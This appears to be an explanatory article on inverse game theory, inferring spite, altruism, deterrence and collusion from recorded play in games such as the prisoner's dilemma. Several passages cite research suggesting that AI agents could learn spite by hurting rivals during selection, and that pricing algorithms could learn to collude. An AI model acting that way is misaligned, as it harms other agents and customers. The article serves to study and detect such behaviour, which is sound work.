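# Inferring utility functions from competitive play to detect harmful strategic behaviour

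## What it means to read motives from competitive play

Inverse game theory is the study of how to infer what players want from how they play. Researchers start with a record of behaviour, such as bids in an auction, prices in a market or moves in a laboratory game, and work out which aims would make that behaviour rational. This reverses ordinary game theory, which predicts behaviour from players' aims. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have worked on versions of the problem, mostly to predict behaviour or design better rules.

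The same methods apply to harmful conduct, such as a firm selling at a loss until its rival closes, or two shops keeping their prices high for years. An observer may want to know whether the harm was the aim, a by-product, a warning, or the result of an understanding between competitors. The record of play is often the only evidence.

### One game, read forwards

The prisoner's dilemma is enough to introduce the vocabulary. Two players choose at the same moment, without talking, whether to cooperate or to defect. The rules then give them points:

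| Your choice | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 for you, 3 for the other | 0 for you, 5 for the other |
| Defect | 5 for you, 0 for the other | 1 for you, 1 for the other |

A player's payoff is what they receive under the rules, which is points here and may be money or profit elsewhere. A utility function describes numerically what the player is trying to achieve, which may involve other players' payoffs. We assume for now that each player cares only about their own points, so utility and payoff are the same.

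A best response is the choice with the highest utility, given what the other player does. Defecting gives a player 5 points instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Defection is therefore the best response to either choice, and mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The dilemma is that both players then get 1 point each, when mutual cooperation would have given them 3 each.

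Regret measures the distance from equilibrium. It is how much more a player would have earned from the best alternative, given what the others did. When both players cooperate, each has a regret of 2, because defecting would have earned 5 instead of 3. A player who cooperates against a defector has a regret of 1. When both defect, neither has any regret, which is what defines a Nash equilibrium.

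Real players slip, misread the rules or get bored. The usual way to allow for this is logit choice, in which players choose better actions more often, but not always. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × its utility), where the precision β measures how closely choices follow utility. At β = 0 the player picks at random, and as β grows the probability of choosing the best action approaches 1. At β = 1, a player who is sure that the other will defect gains 1 point by defecting too, and does so 73% of the time. A player who is sure that the other will cooperate gains 2 points by defecting, and does so 88% of the time. If both players choose in this way, and each allows for the other's slips, they reach a quantal response equilibrium, which *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) credits to McKelvey and Palfrey's 1995 work. In this game, at β = 1, each player then defects about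 77% of the time.

### The same game, read backwards

Now keep the play and hide the aims. The observer has the demonstrations, meaning the recorded play, and knows the payoffs, but does not know what the players were trying to obtain. One extra number is the simplest way to let utility depart from payoff:

utility = own payoff + w × other's payoff

The weight w is zero for a self-interested player, positive for an altruistic one and negative for a spiteful one. Experimental economists have long used this form. In *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, Levine (1998) fixed the weight on a player's own money at 1 and asked what weight on the opponent's money would account for how people bargain. At w = 1 a player values the other's points as much as their own, so two such players want the same thing. At w = −1 a player cares only about their lead over the other, so between two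 such players one's gain is the other's loss. In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026) call w = 1 "prosocial", w = 0 "egoistic" and w = −1 "antisocial". Other authors scale the weight differently. In *Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions*, Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham describe bidders who maximise a weighted average of their own profit and their competitors' losses. If a share α of the weight goes to the losses, then w = −α/(1 − α), so an even split means w = −1.

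Suppose the observer watches a single round in which both players defect, and assumes that neither made a mistake. Against a defector, defecting is worth 1 + w and cooperating is worth 5w. Defection is a best response when 1 + w ≥ 5w, so the observer learns only that w ≤ ¼. Strong spite, plain self-interest and mild goodwill too weak to make cooperation the better choice all fit. The feasible set is the set of all utilities compatible with the play and the assumptions, and here it contains every w ≤ ¼. Had both players cooperated, the condition would have been 3 + 3w ≥ 5, or w ≥ ⅔.

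A utility is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would single it out. After a thousand more rounds of mutual defection, the observer would still know only that w ≤ ¼, so w is not identifiable from that kind of data. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) describes the same ambiguity for games that unfold over time.

With logit choice the observer can also use frequencies, because they reflect how much a player stood to gain. As computed above, a player with w = 0 and β = 1 would defect 73% of the time against opponents certain to defect and 88% of the time against opponents certain to cooperate. A player with w = −1 would defect equally often against both, because defecting is worth 5 more than cooperating whichever way the other moves. The difference in defection rates between opponents is therefore much more informative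 about motive than the overall rate.

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed inferring consumers' preferences from their purchases, an approach now called revealed preference. Each purchase rules out the preferences under which another affordable basket would have been better. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell posed a similar problem for a machine or an animal that acts over time. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means finding a reward function, a utility handed out step by step, under which an observed sequence of actions is optimal or nearly so. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell extended the problem to games in *Computational Rationalization* (2011). Because a player's best action in a game depends on what the others do, they replaced optimality with regret. They also repeated a warning from the single-agent work that a utility of zero everywhere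 makes any behaviour look rational. In *Inverse Game Theory* (2016, first published in 2015), Kuleshov and Schrijvers showed that the equilibrium conditions are linear inequalities in the unknown utilities, such as 1 + w ≥ 5w. A computer can solve these inequalities quickly if the structure of the game is known, even where computing a Nash equilibrium from given utilities is hard.

*Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2021) treats "inverse game theory", "the inverse equilibrium problem" and "multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning" as names for the same problem. Econometricians work on a closely related problem when they estimate firms' costs from prices and sales.

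### Four meanings of acting against others

Conduct described as "acting against the interests of others" can have quite different motives. Villin and Dimitrakakis warn that the same behaviour can come from a wish to help, to harm or to manipulate. For harmful conduct, the four cases that matter most are self-interest, spite, deterrence and collusion.

Self-interested players often harm others. A player who defects against a cooperator lowers the other's score by 3 points, and w = 0 fully explains that choice. Poker players take their opponents' money because it is the only money they can win. Removing the gain from harm tests for self-interest, because a self-interested player then has no reason to cause it.

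Spite is the willingness to give up some of one's own payoff in order to lower another's, with no later gain expected. The prisoner's dilemma cannot reveal spite, because defecting never lowers the defector's own payoff. An added rule could reveal it by letting a player give up 1 point after the round to destroy 2 of the other's. A self-interested player who will never meet the other again keeps the point. Giving it up is worthwhile only if −1 − 2w is above zero, which means w is below −½. In general, a player will give up c points to destroy h of the other's only if w is below −c/h. Biologists often use a narrower definition that goes back to W. D. Hamilton, under which a spiteful creature harms itself in order to harm another *more*. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) takes up a model by Morgan and Steiglitz with a "degree of spite" between 0 and 1, which is −w in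 the notation used here. This model is consistent with Hamilton's definition, because a player whose w lies between −1 and 0 gives up points only to destroy a larger number of the other's.

Even giving up a point to destroy a rival's points is weaker evidence of spite than it looks. It could be a mistake, since under logit choice with β = 3 a purely self-interested player would do it about one time in twenty. Or the observer may have the payoffs wrong. If the organisers give a prize to whoever finishes ahead, a self-interested player has good reason to give up 1 point to destroy 2 of the rival's, and an observer who knows only about the points will mistake this for spite. Brandt and colleagues point out that in a closed market a competitor's loss today is likely to become a firm's own gain later, so a firm may bid as if it were spiteful even when it bears no ill will.

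A player may punish another to change how they play in later rounds. Suppose two players meet repeatedly, and one gives up 1 point after each defection to destroy 2 of the defector's points. If this moves the pair from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, the punisher earns 3 points a round instead of 1, so one further round more than makes up for the lost point. A weight of w = 0 fully explains the punishment, although a single act of it looks exactly like spite. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* distinguishes these motives by what the agent values for its own sake. A spiteful agent is intrinsically motivated to frustrate others' preferences, at least under some conditions. A vengeful agent intrinsically values harm to those it believes have wronged it. An agent that punishes only to influence later conduct is neither. In principle, an observer can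 tell deterrence from spite or vengeance by checking whether the agent still punishes in the last round, or when the victim could never trace the punishment, because an agent that only wants to deter has no reason to punish in either case.

Vengefulness also shows that w need not be a fixed trait. In Levine's model, the weight a player places on an opponent's money is (a + λb)/(1 + λ), where a is the player's own disposition, b is the disposition the player attributes to the opponent, and λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the opponent's disposition matters. If a mildly kind player with a = 0.2 believes the opponent has b = −0.6, and λ = 0.5, the weight is about −0.07, so the player becomes slightly spiteful, but only towards this opponent.

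Deterrence may be the reason a spiteful disposition exists. Rivals give way to an agent they believe will fight no matter what it loses, so evolution or training could favour agents that actually enjoy fighting. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers this a plausible origin of human vengefulness, but also cites a review which found that people often take revenge in ways that make no sense as deterrence. A motive that arose because it deterred rivals can therefore still be spite, and the agent's present motive, rather than its origin, predicts what the agent will do when nobody is left to deter.

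Collusion turns the signs round. It is conduct by which competitors keep their joint profit above the competitive level at the expense of third parties, usually customers. Give the two players shops, and let cooperating mean a high price and defecting a price cut. Add the customers, who together gain 2 points if both prices are high, 6 if one shop cuts and 10 if both do. Now let each shopkeeper have a weight w on the rival's payoff and a weight v on the customers'. Facing a rival with a high price, a shopkeeper does best to hold the price if 3 + 3w + 2v is at least 5 + 6v, or 3w ≥ 2 + 4v. A shopkeeper indifferent to customers (v = 0) needs w ≥ ⅔, which is warm regard for a competitor. (A shopkeeper indifferent to the rival who positively disliked customers, with v at −½ or lower, would do the same, though few people would try that explanation first.)

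An observer who looked only at how the shops treat each other would thus find altruism, and one who looked for negative weights would find none. To interpret the sign of w, we need to know whose payoff it weighs. Economists who study mergers and shared ownership use such a weight on a rival's profit, running from 0 for independent firms to 1 for a full cartel, and Edgeworth wrote of a coefficient of "effective sympathy" as early as 1881. *Empathy in Bimatrix Games* (2017) allows a separate weight for each other player, so that one person can be altruistic towards some neighbours and spiteful towards others. Villin and Dimitrakakis more simply assume that an agent has a single weight for everyone it meets. That may be enough to describe a person's general temperament, but it can't describe a firm that spares its rival and not its customers.

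The warm regard may also be an illusion. Suppose both shopkeepers have w = 0, and each holds the high price until the other cuts, then cuts in every later round. If each round has an even chance of being followed by another, holding the price earns 3 points a round, or 6 in expectation. Cutting earns 5 at once and 1 a round afterwards, which is also 6 in expectation. If another round is more likely than that, holding the high price earns more. An observer who treated each round as a separate game would credit both shopkeepers with w ≥ ⅔, although each wants only their own profit and fears a price war. Collusion therefore needs neither goodwill between competitors nor malice towards customers. It depends on how the competitors' strategies respond to one another, which an estimate of w captures only indirectly.

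### Why estimate a utility instead of counting harmful acts

Counting how often a player's choices reduce another player's points is much easier than inferring motives, but motives help predict what the player will do when the rules change. For example, a self-interested player (w = 0) and a spiteful player (w = −1) who both always defect have identical records. If the rules change so that defecting against a cooperator earns 2 points instead of 5, the self-interested player will start cooperating with cooperators, because that earns 3 points. The spiteful player, who values an outcome at their own points minus the other player's, will keep defecting, because defecting against a cooperator is worth 2 − 0 = 2 and cooperating is worth 3 − 3 = 0. A regulator who had only counted harmful choices would expect the new rule to work equally well on both players.

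For Waugh and colleagues, the principal justification for inferring utilities is that the observer can then ask what the same agents would do if the problem changed but their preferences did not. *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan, 2026) lists the practical uses as prediction, counterfactual analysis (working out what would have happened in other circumstances) and mechanism design (choosing rules under which rational play leads to a desired result).

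There is some evidence that the approach works. Levine estimated a distribution of weights from one bargaining game and the last round of a second game. With no parameters left to adjust, that distribution predicted play in the second game's earlier rounds reasonably well. Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, fitted a game to data from Spanish electricity markets and forecast prices better than ARIMA, a standard statistical method for time series. Levine's test is better evidence about motives than price forecasts in a market whose rules stay the same, because the players faced different decisions from those that supplied most of the estimate. However, a utility that fits behaviour in one setting may not transfer to another. Fu and colleagues found that naively learned rewards produced undesirable behaviour once the other players changed, and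 Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, warn that a reward that explains behaviour can still be a poor basis for decisions.

Another weakness of counting is that it would mix punishments that support cooperation with those that feed conflict. *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, a call for research proposals from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds work on cooperation among AI systems, lists punitiveness as a trait that can do either, depending on the setting. The foundation gives high priority to ways of measuring what the most advanced AI systems tend to do, as distinct from what they can do, and its examples include vengefulness and spite.

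The Center on Long-Term Risk also lists "concrete tests for spite" among its planned work. It argues that an agent which values its opponent's losses has less reason to avoid a mutually destructive conflict, and that preferences are likely to outlast other features of an agent's behaviour because agents tend to protect them. It adds that ordinary training could produce such preferences, because if developers keep the highest-scoring agent in a group, an agent can improve its chance of being kept by hurting the others. In the centre's *Measurement Research Agenda*, Taylor sets two requirements for a useful test. It must distinguish disproportionate punishment from deterrence and from the enforcement of reasonable norms. It should also predict behaviour outside the setting in which it was run, because nobody can yet simulate a high-stakes conflict between powerful AI systems faithfully enough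 to check the prediction there.

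## What observed play can and cannot pin down in theory

Suppose an observer sees two players defect in every round of the prisoner's dilemma and knows nothing else, not even the points. Let u(D, C) be a player's utility from defecting when the other cooperates, and likewise for the other three outcomes. If the play is a Nash equilibrium, the observer can infer only that u(D, D) ≥ u(C, D) for each player. In larger games, equilibrium play still reveals only inequalities of this kind, one for each action the player could have taken instead. The observed strategy must be worth at least as much as that action, averaged over what the opponent does.

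### Many games behind one equilibrium

The inequality u(D, D) ≥ u(C, D) limits only the difference between two utilities. It still holds if we add 100 to both, double both or set both to zero. Kuleshov and Schrijvers exclude the all-zero answer by requiring each player's utilities to add up to 1. This also fixes their scale, but infinitely many games remain.

The other two utilities, u(C, C) and u(D, C), do not appear in the condition at all, because the opponent never cooperated. They can take any value. In an early version of their paper, Freihaut and Ramponi illustrate the problem with the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can only catch together, and a hare, which either can catch alone. Suppose the observer sees both hunt the stag. These two games both fit:

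| Player 1, player 2 | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Stag, stag | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Stag, hare | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| Hare, stag | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Hare, hare | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In the first game, hunting the stag is best whatever the partner does. In the second, a hunter whose partner hunts the stag does equally well with either choice, and there are two more equilibria in which one hunter takes the hare and leaves the other worse off.

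The difference also matters for judging motives, if the numbers are read as payoffs. Neither hunter switched to the hare. In the first game, switching would have made the hunter and the partner lose 2 points each, so only a hunter with w below −1 would have done it, and not switching is compatible with considerable spite. In the second, the hunter would have lost nothing and the partner 3 points, so a hunter with even slight spite would have switched, and not switching rules out spite.

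A reward that fits observed play can also give poor predictions of new play. In the published version of their paper, Freihaut and Ramponi prove that in some games a reward fits the observed equilibrium perfectly, yet players who follow a new equilibrium computed from that reward have a regret of order 1/(1 − γ) in the true game. Here γ is the discount factor, the weight of the next round relative to the present one. At γ = 0.99, this regret is about a hundred rounds' worth of reward, the same order as the total reward at stake. They also consider requiring the reward to fit every equilibrium of the true game instead of one. That would remove much of the ambiguity, but the observer would have to know all those equilibria, and even computing one is generally intractable.

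An observer who knows the points can infer much more. If utility has the form own payoff + w × other's payoff, the only unknown is w, instead of four separate utilities, and the condition is 1 + w ≥ 5w, or w ≤ ¼. More of the same play will not narrow this range, but a different game might. Kuleshov and Schrijvers allow for this by pooling the inequalities from several games between the same players. The rule change discussed earlier, which cut the reward for defecting against a cooperator from 5 points to 2, provides such a game. A player who now cooperates with cooperators must have 3 + 3w ≥ 2, or w ≥ −⅓, so the two games together put w between −⅓ and ¼. A player who still defects must have w ≤ −⅓, which means the player is spiteful.

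### One stray act of cooperation

Assuming exact equilibrium can mislead an observer when players are not perfectly consistent. A player who uses two actions in equilibrium must be indifferent between them, or they would use only the better one, so the inequality becomes an equation. If a player who faces a constant defector cooperates once in a thousand rounds, and the observer treats this as part of an exact equilibrium, then 1 + w = 5w and w is exactly ¼. The observer would then infer mild altruism from a single slip, even though the player may be very spiteful.

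More data does not reliably solve this. A player who cooperates on average once every thousand rounds has a 37% chance of never cooperating in a thousand rounds, and however long the record is, a player could cooperate rarely enough to go unnoticed. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) prove in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* that this makes the feasible set impossible to learn in general from exact equilibrium play. Two almost indistinguishable records can fit very different sets of games.

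They offer two solutions. One is to assume that any action a player uses has at least some minimum probability. If that minimum is 1%, about 300 rounds are enough to be 95% sure of seeing any given action that the player uses. The other is to allow players an average regret of up to α. Suppose that α is 0.1 points and our player cooperates with the constant defector in 5% of rounds. Each act of cooperation lowers the player's utility by 1 − 4w, so the average regret is 0.05 × (1 − 4w), which is within the tolerance if w is at least −0.25. A similar calculation for the rounds of defection gives an upper limit of about 0.28. If the player cooperates in only 1% of rounds, the lower limit falls to −2.25. Rarer cooperation is therefore compatible with more spite, which is much more sensible than an estimate that jumps between a single point and an infinite range.

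The tolerance has a price in data. To learn the feasible set to within a distance ε, with a probability of failure of at most δ, an observer of a game with n actions per player needs a number of rounds of the order of

(n + log(1/δ)) / (ε²α).

Halving the error takes four times as many rounds, and halving the tolerance takes twice as many. Barbara and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. For small ε, a simple procedure achieves it. The procedure counts how often each player used each action and keeps every game in which those frequencies would be an approximate equilibrium.

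These are rates for learning the feasible *set*, which can be wide even when it is known exactly. For example, always defecting against a defector is consistent with slight altruism, self-interest or any degree of spite. The results also assume that each round is an independent draw from fixed strategies, which excludes players who are still learning and players who punish what the other did in earlier rounds.

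### What mistakes reveal

A tolerance treats mistakes as something to forgive. Logit choice treats them as evidence, because players make cheap mistakes more often than expensive ones. If the probability of each action is proportional to exp(β × its utility), then the odds of defecting, meaning the probability of defecting divided by the probability of cooperating, are exp(β × u(defect)) / exp(β × u(cooperate)). Taking logarithms gives

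log-odds of defecting = β × (utility of defecting − utility of cooperating).

If the opponent is certain to cooperate, defecting is worth 5 and cooperating is worth 3 + 3w, so the log-odds of defecting are β(2 − 3w). If the opponent is certain to defect, defecting is worth 1 + w and cooperating is worth 5w, so the log-odds of defecting are β(1 − 4w).

Suppose a player defects against cooperators 97% of the time, which is a log-odds of 3.5. A self-interested player with β = 1.75 would do this, and so would a spiteful player with w = −0.5 and β = 1. In fact every w below ⅔ fits, if we choose β to match. Spite makes defection more attractive, so a spiteful player who chooses less precisely can have the same record as a self-interested player who chooses more precisely. Their behaviour towards defectors is different:

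| w | β that gives 97% against cooperators | Log-odds against defectors | Defection against defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⅓ | 3.5 | −1.17 | 24% |
| 0 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 85% |
| −0.5 | 1 | 3 | 95% |
| −1 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 97% |

A hundred rounds against known defectors would usually be enough to tell w = 0 from w = −0.5, since the first player would defect about 85 times and the second about 95. Telling w = −0.5 from w = −1 would take many more. If we call the two log-odds L₁ (against cooperators) and L₂ (against defectors), the solution is

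β = (4L₁ − 3L₂)/5 and w = (L₁ − 2L₂)/(4L₁ − 3L₂).

With L₁ = 3.5 and L₂ = 3, for example, β = 1 and w = −0.5.

The calculation needs a player who makes some mistakes. A player who never cooperates has infinite log-odds against both opponents, so the observer can again infer only inequalities. Freihaut and Ramponi's guarantee for games with logit choice has the same weakness. The number of samples it requires grows with the fourth power of 1/Δ, where Δ is the probability of the rarest action, so if a player's rarest mistake becomes half as common, it requires sixteen times as many samples. This is an upper bound and fewer samples may be enough, but in general the better somebody plays, the harder it is to learn from their play what they want.

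The observer must also know what the player expected. In a quantal response equilibrium, players respond to the opponent's average behaviour. If the opponent cooperates in a share q of rounds, the player's log-odds of defecting are β × [(1 + q) − w(4 − q)] in every round. This single number cannot determine both β and w. *Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games* (Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko, 2026) considers a different model, in which each player makes a logit response to the opponent's last move, and tests it on simulated games of Chicken. If people play this way, an observer can sort the rounds by the opponent's previous move and obtain the log-odds of defecting after each move from a single pair of players, as long as the opponent's moves vary. An observer who can join the game as the opponent could create this variation. But the two models give different estimates from the same record,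 and the record may be too short to show which model is right.

### Counting equations

The two log-odds above are linear equations in the unknowns β and βw:

L₁ = 2β − 3βw

L₂ = β − 4βw

The two equations have a single solution because they have two unknowns and neither is a multiple of the other. Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, turn this into a general test for two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. They assume that the players are in a quantal response equilibrium, that the observer knows its precision, and that the payoff of each outcome is a weighted sum of d known features, with the weights unknown. If the players have m and n actions, comparing the log-odds of each action with those of a reference action gives m + n − 2 equations. The weights are identifiable if and only if these equations have rank d,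 meaning that d of them are independent.

In a game where each player has three actions, such as rock-paper-scissors with unknown stakes, observed play gives only four equations for nine unknown payoffs. Without further assumptions, no amount of play will reveal all nine. An observer may be able to recover them by assuming they can be described with four or fewer numbers, but the play itself does not supply that assumption.

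When the rank condition fails, Liao and colleagues estimate the whole set of weights that fit, subject to a limit on their size. The error of the estimated set shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds. They also discuss choosing the smallest weights in the set to get a single stable answer. This is reasonable for forecasting, but it could mislead someone looking for harmful motives. After constant defection, the rule would pick w = 0, because zero is the smallest value in magnitude in the range w ≤ ¼, and the player would appear self-interested by default.

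Outside zero-sum games the shortage of equations is worse, because each player has their own payoff table. Freihaut and Ramponi point out that a player's reward in each situation depends on both players' actions, while the player's behaviour gives only one condition for each of the player's own actions. At best, an observer can recover each action's *average* reward, given how the opponent plays, up to a constant. Even this requires seeing the player respond to at least two opponents who behave differently enough, and the average rewards must be the same against both.

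Full recovery is possible when the reward is the sum of one part that depends only on the player's own action and another that depends only on the opponent's, and the observer has suitably varied data. This assumption is a poor fit for questions about spite. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is worth 2 − 3w more than cooperating if the opponent cooperates, and 1 − 4w more if the opponent defects. A sum of separate parts would make these two advantages equal, which happens only at w = −1, so an analyst who imposed that structure would be assuming that the players were spiteful before looking at the data.

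*Blind Inverse Game Theory* examines zero-sum games in which the observer doesn't know the precision either. Doubling all the rewards and halving the precision leaves behaviour unchanged, so a careful player with little at stake looks the same as a careless player with a lot at stake. The paper resolves this by assuming that the overall size of the reward weights is known. Both the weights and the precision are then identifiable if and only if the rank condition holds and the players do not choose completely at random. If the assumed size is wrong, the estimated precision is wrong in proportion, but the relative sizes of the weights are still right.

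That last result is encouraging for the study of motives because w is itself a relative size, the weight a player puts on the other's payoff divided by the weight on their own. An observer can therefore estimate w without knowing how much a point matters to the player, provided that the data separate the two weights. In the prisoner's dilemma, observing play against both cooperators and defectors separates them.

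### Errors that can explain anything

All of this depends on the logit formula, which is only one way to model imprecise choice. In a general quantal response equilibrium, a random error is added to the utility of each action, and the player picks the action with the highest total. Logit choice corresponds to errors that are independent and all follow one particular bell-shaped distribution. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that without this restriction, any frequencies of play in any game can be a quantal response equilibrium, as long as every action is sometimes played. This holds even if the errors must average zero and be independent across actions, or if they must all have the same distribution but may depend on one another.

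Their construction can be applied to spite. Suppose a player can give up 1 point to destroy 2 of another player's, and does so at 70% of opportunities, with no future to consider. This looks like spite, but it also fits a purely self-interested player who misjudges the value of destruction, overestimating it by 1.5 points 70% of the time and underestimating it by 3.5 points the other 30%. These errors average out to zero. Since destruction costs 1 point, it looks worthwhile to this player only when they overestimate it, so they destroy at exactly 70% of opportunities. No record of this one game could therefore rule out the self-interested explanation.

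The paper concludes that, without stronger assumptions about errors, observed play in a single game contains no information about unknown payoffs, which is a stronger claim than that the answer is not unique. It still supports using quantal response equilibrium, provided researchers are clear about what a good fit proves. An error can also stand for something real that the model leaves out, such as a cost only the player knows.

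One solution is to assume that players choose better actions more often than worse ones. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey proposed this as part of a "regular" quantal response equilibrium. A player who destroys at 70% of opportunities must then prefer destruction to keeping the point, so w is below −½. The assumption holds whenever swapping the actions' labels would leave the distribution of errors unchanged. It is fairly mild, although it rules out a player who is systematically wrong about one particular action.

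Another is to assume that errors follow the same distribution in different games. An action should then become more common when its expected payoff rises relative to the others, so changes in behaviour carry information. The comparison of cooperators and defectors relied on this assumption when it used one β for both. Without the assumption, the log-odds of 3.5 and 3 that indicated w = −0.5 also fit a self-interested player whose precision is 1.75 against cooperators and 3 against defectors. People often concentrate harder in some situations than in others. Haile and colleagues note that Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002) tested and rejected a fixed error distribution, and that Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) found that it predicted behaviour poorly across different games. An estimate of w based on comparing games is therefore more credible if the stakes and the difficulty of the decision are similar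 in all of them.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split an agent into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward into behaviour, with all the agent's biases and mistakes. If the planner can be anything, even an observer who knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation can't work out the two parts, because for every reward function there is some planner that would produce the same behaviour. Seeing the agent in more environments doesn't help.

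Preferring the simplest explanation of a player's behaviour is not enough to identify what the player wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and show that some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. One is that the agent wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. Another is that it wants to do precisely what it does at each moment. They also show that reversing both the planner and the reward makes the description only slightly longer. An agent that skilfully pursues a goal behaves exactly like one that has the opposite goal and always picks the worst available action. Simplicity therefore cannot distinguish a rival who is trying to harm you from one who is trying to help you but always picks the worst way to do it.

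The proof covers these absurd and reversed explanations for any reasonable programming language. The claim that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones is a conjecture, based on the number and variety of human biases. But the reversal alone is enough to rule out simplicity as a test for hostile motives.

To choose between explanations that fit the same play, the observer needs an assumption about the planner or the reward that does not come from the behaviour itself. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and argue that people must share many of them, since we often agree about what others want and when they are being foolish. The formula own payoff + w × other's payoff includes one, because it fixes the weight on a player's own payoff at +1. This excludes the devoted friend with reversed judgement, who would need a weight of −1 on their own payoff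 and a negative β. Hardly anyone would object to this assumption for a person playing for money, but it would be a stronger one for a program whose designers may have given it no interest in points.

### Why a zero-sum game hides spite

Some assumptions that make inference possible also make it impossible to tell whether a player wants to harm their opponent. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who gains g points takes them from the opponent. If the player puts weight w on the opponent's payoff, their utility is g + w × (−g), or (1 − w)g. Any w below 1 only rescales the player's utility by a positive factor, so all such players rank the actions in the same way. A perfectly rational player who enjoys the opponent's losses therefore plays poker against a single opponent exactly as one who cares only about their own winnings would.

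Logit choice doesn't help here. The log-odds of any two actions are β(1 − w) times their difference in points, so an observer can estimate only the product β(1 − w). A self-interested player with β = 2, a spiteful player with w = −1 and β = 1, and a kind player with w = ½ and β = 4 all choose each action with the same probability against any opponent. Each new comparison of actions adds only a multiple of the same equation, so the rank never rises above 1. An observer can recognise spite only when a player gives up points to harm the opponent, and in such a game harming the opponent always gains the player points.

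In a three-player zero-sum game, a player can accept a loss to hurt one opponent, which benefits the other. An observer could then, in principle, detect a grudge against that opponent. But if the player gives both opponents' payoffs the same weight, only their total matters, and that total is still the negative of the player's own payoff, so the observer cannot distinguish spite towards both opponents from self-interest.

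An analyst can also apply a zero-sum method to a game that is not zero-sum. The method then looks for a pair of utilities that are exact opposites. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players' utilities are exact opposites when both have w = −1, since each then values an outcome at their own points minus the other's. Using the method here therefore assumes from the start that the players are spiteful. It would return the best-fitting zero-sum game whatever the players wanted, so its output could not count as evidence that they were hostile.

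This limits what the methods of Liao and colleagues and *Blind Inverse Game Theory* can contribute to detecting harm, despite their clear guarantees. Liao and colleagues suggest using their method to audit pricing algorithms, and mention that such algorithms can learn to keep prices above the competitive level. But if two firms' profits always add up to the same amount, the firms cannot raise their joint profit, so a zero-sum model cannot represent collusion between them. The results of Barbara and colleagues and of Freihaut and Ramponi also cover games that are not zero-sum. They leave more possibilities open, including spite.

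### Punishment that deters and punishment that avenges

Repeated play raises a different difficulty, because a self-interested player may punish to deter. Their willingness to punish depends on how much cooperation they expect to gain.

Take again two players stuck in mutual defection, one of whom can give up 1 point to destroy 2 of the other's. Let K be the number of rounds of mutual cooperation that the punisher expects to gain by doing this. Each such round gives both players 3 points instead of 1, which is worth 2 + 2w to the punisher. Punishing is then worth

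−1 − 2w + K(2 + 2w),

and for K below 1 this is positive when w < (K − ½)/(1 − K).

If the punisher expects no change in behaviour, then K = 0 and only a w below −½ explains the punishment. The threshold rises to −⅓ at K = ¼ and to zero at K = ½. When K is above ½, even a purely self-interested player will punish. K is already ½ if each round has an even chance of being followed by another, so that one more round is expected on average, and the punishment has an even chance of working. An observer who analyses each round as a separate game assumes that K = 0, and will wrongly conclude that every player who successfully disciplines an opponent is spiteful.

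The observer sees the punishment but not K, which exists only in the punisher's mind. To learn about w, the observer needs situations where K must be zero whatever the punisher believes about the opponent's character.

A last round that both players know is the last helps distinguish vengeance from punishment meant to deter. With β = 3, a self-interested player would punish in that round about 5% of the time, by mistake, while a vengeful player who puts a weight of −1 on the payoff of those who have wronged them would punish about 95% of the time. Earlier rounds also help. A player who punishes to deter should do so less as the end approaches, because there is less future cooperation to gain, while a vengeful player should show no such decline.

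It matters when the players learn which round is last. If they know from the start, and each knows the other is self-interested, the threat of punishment can stop working. Punishment is pointless in the last round, so everyone defects there. Punishment in the round before then can't change anything either, and so on back to the first round. The cleanest design is to announce the last round just before it starts, when the players have already shown how they behave while they expect more rounds. Nobody who might deal with the punisher later should be watching, because the punisher might punish to build a reputation for toughness.

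The other situation is unseen punishment, in which the victim cannot tell the loss from bad luck and no one else finds out. This also makes K zero, and it can happen in the middle of a long game. An agent that keeps punishing in secret is not doing it to deter. The test is less symmetrical than the first, though, because an agent that stops may still be vengeful, as some avengers want their victims to know why they are suffering.

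Neither test separates vengefulness from spite in general. For that, the observer also needs to see how the agent treats someone who has done it no wrong:

| | Self-interested player who deters | Vengeful player | Spiteful player |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a defection, with a long future ahead | Punishes if it is likely to work | Punishes | Punishes |
| After a defection, in a known last round | Does not punish | Punishes | Punishes |
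| After a defection, unseen | Does not punish | May punish | Punishes |
| Unprovoked, in a known last round | Does no costly harm | Does no costly harm | Harms |

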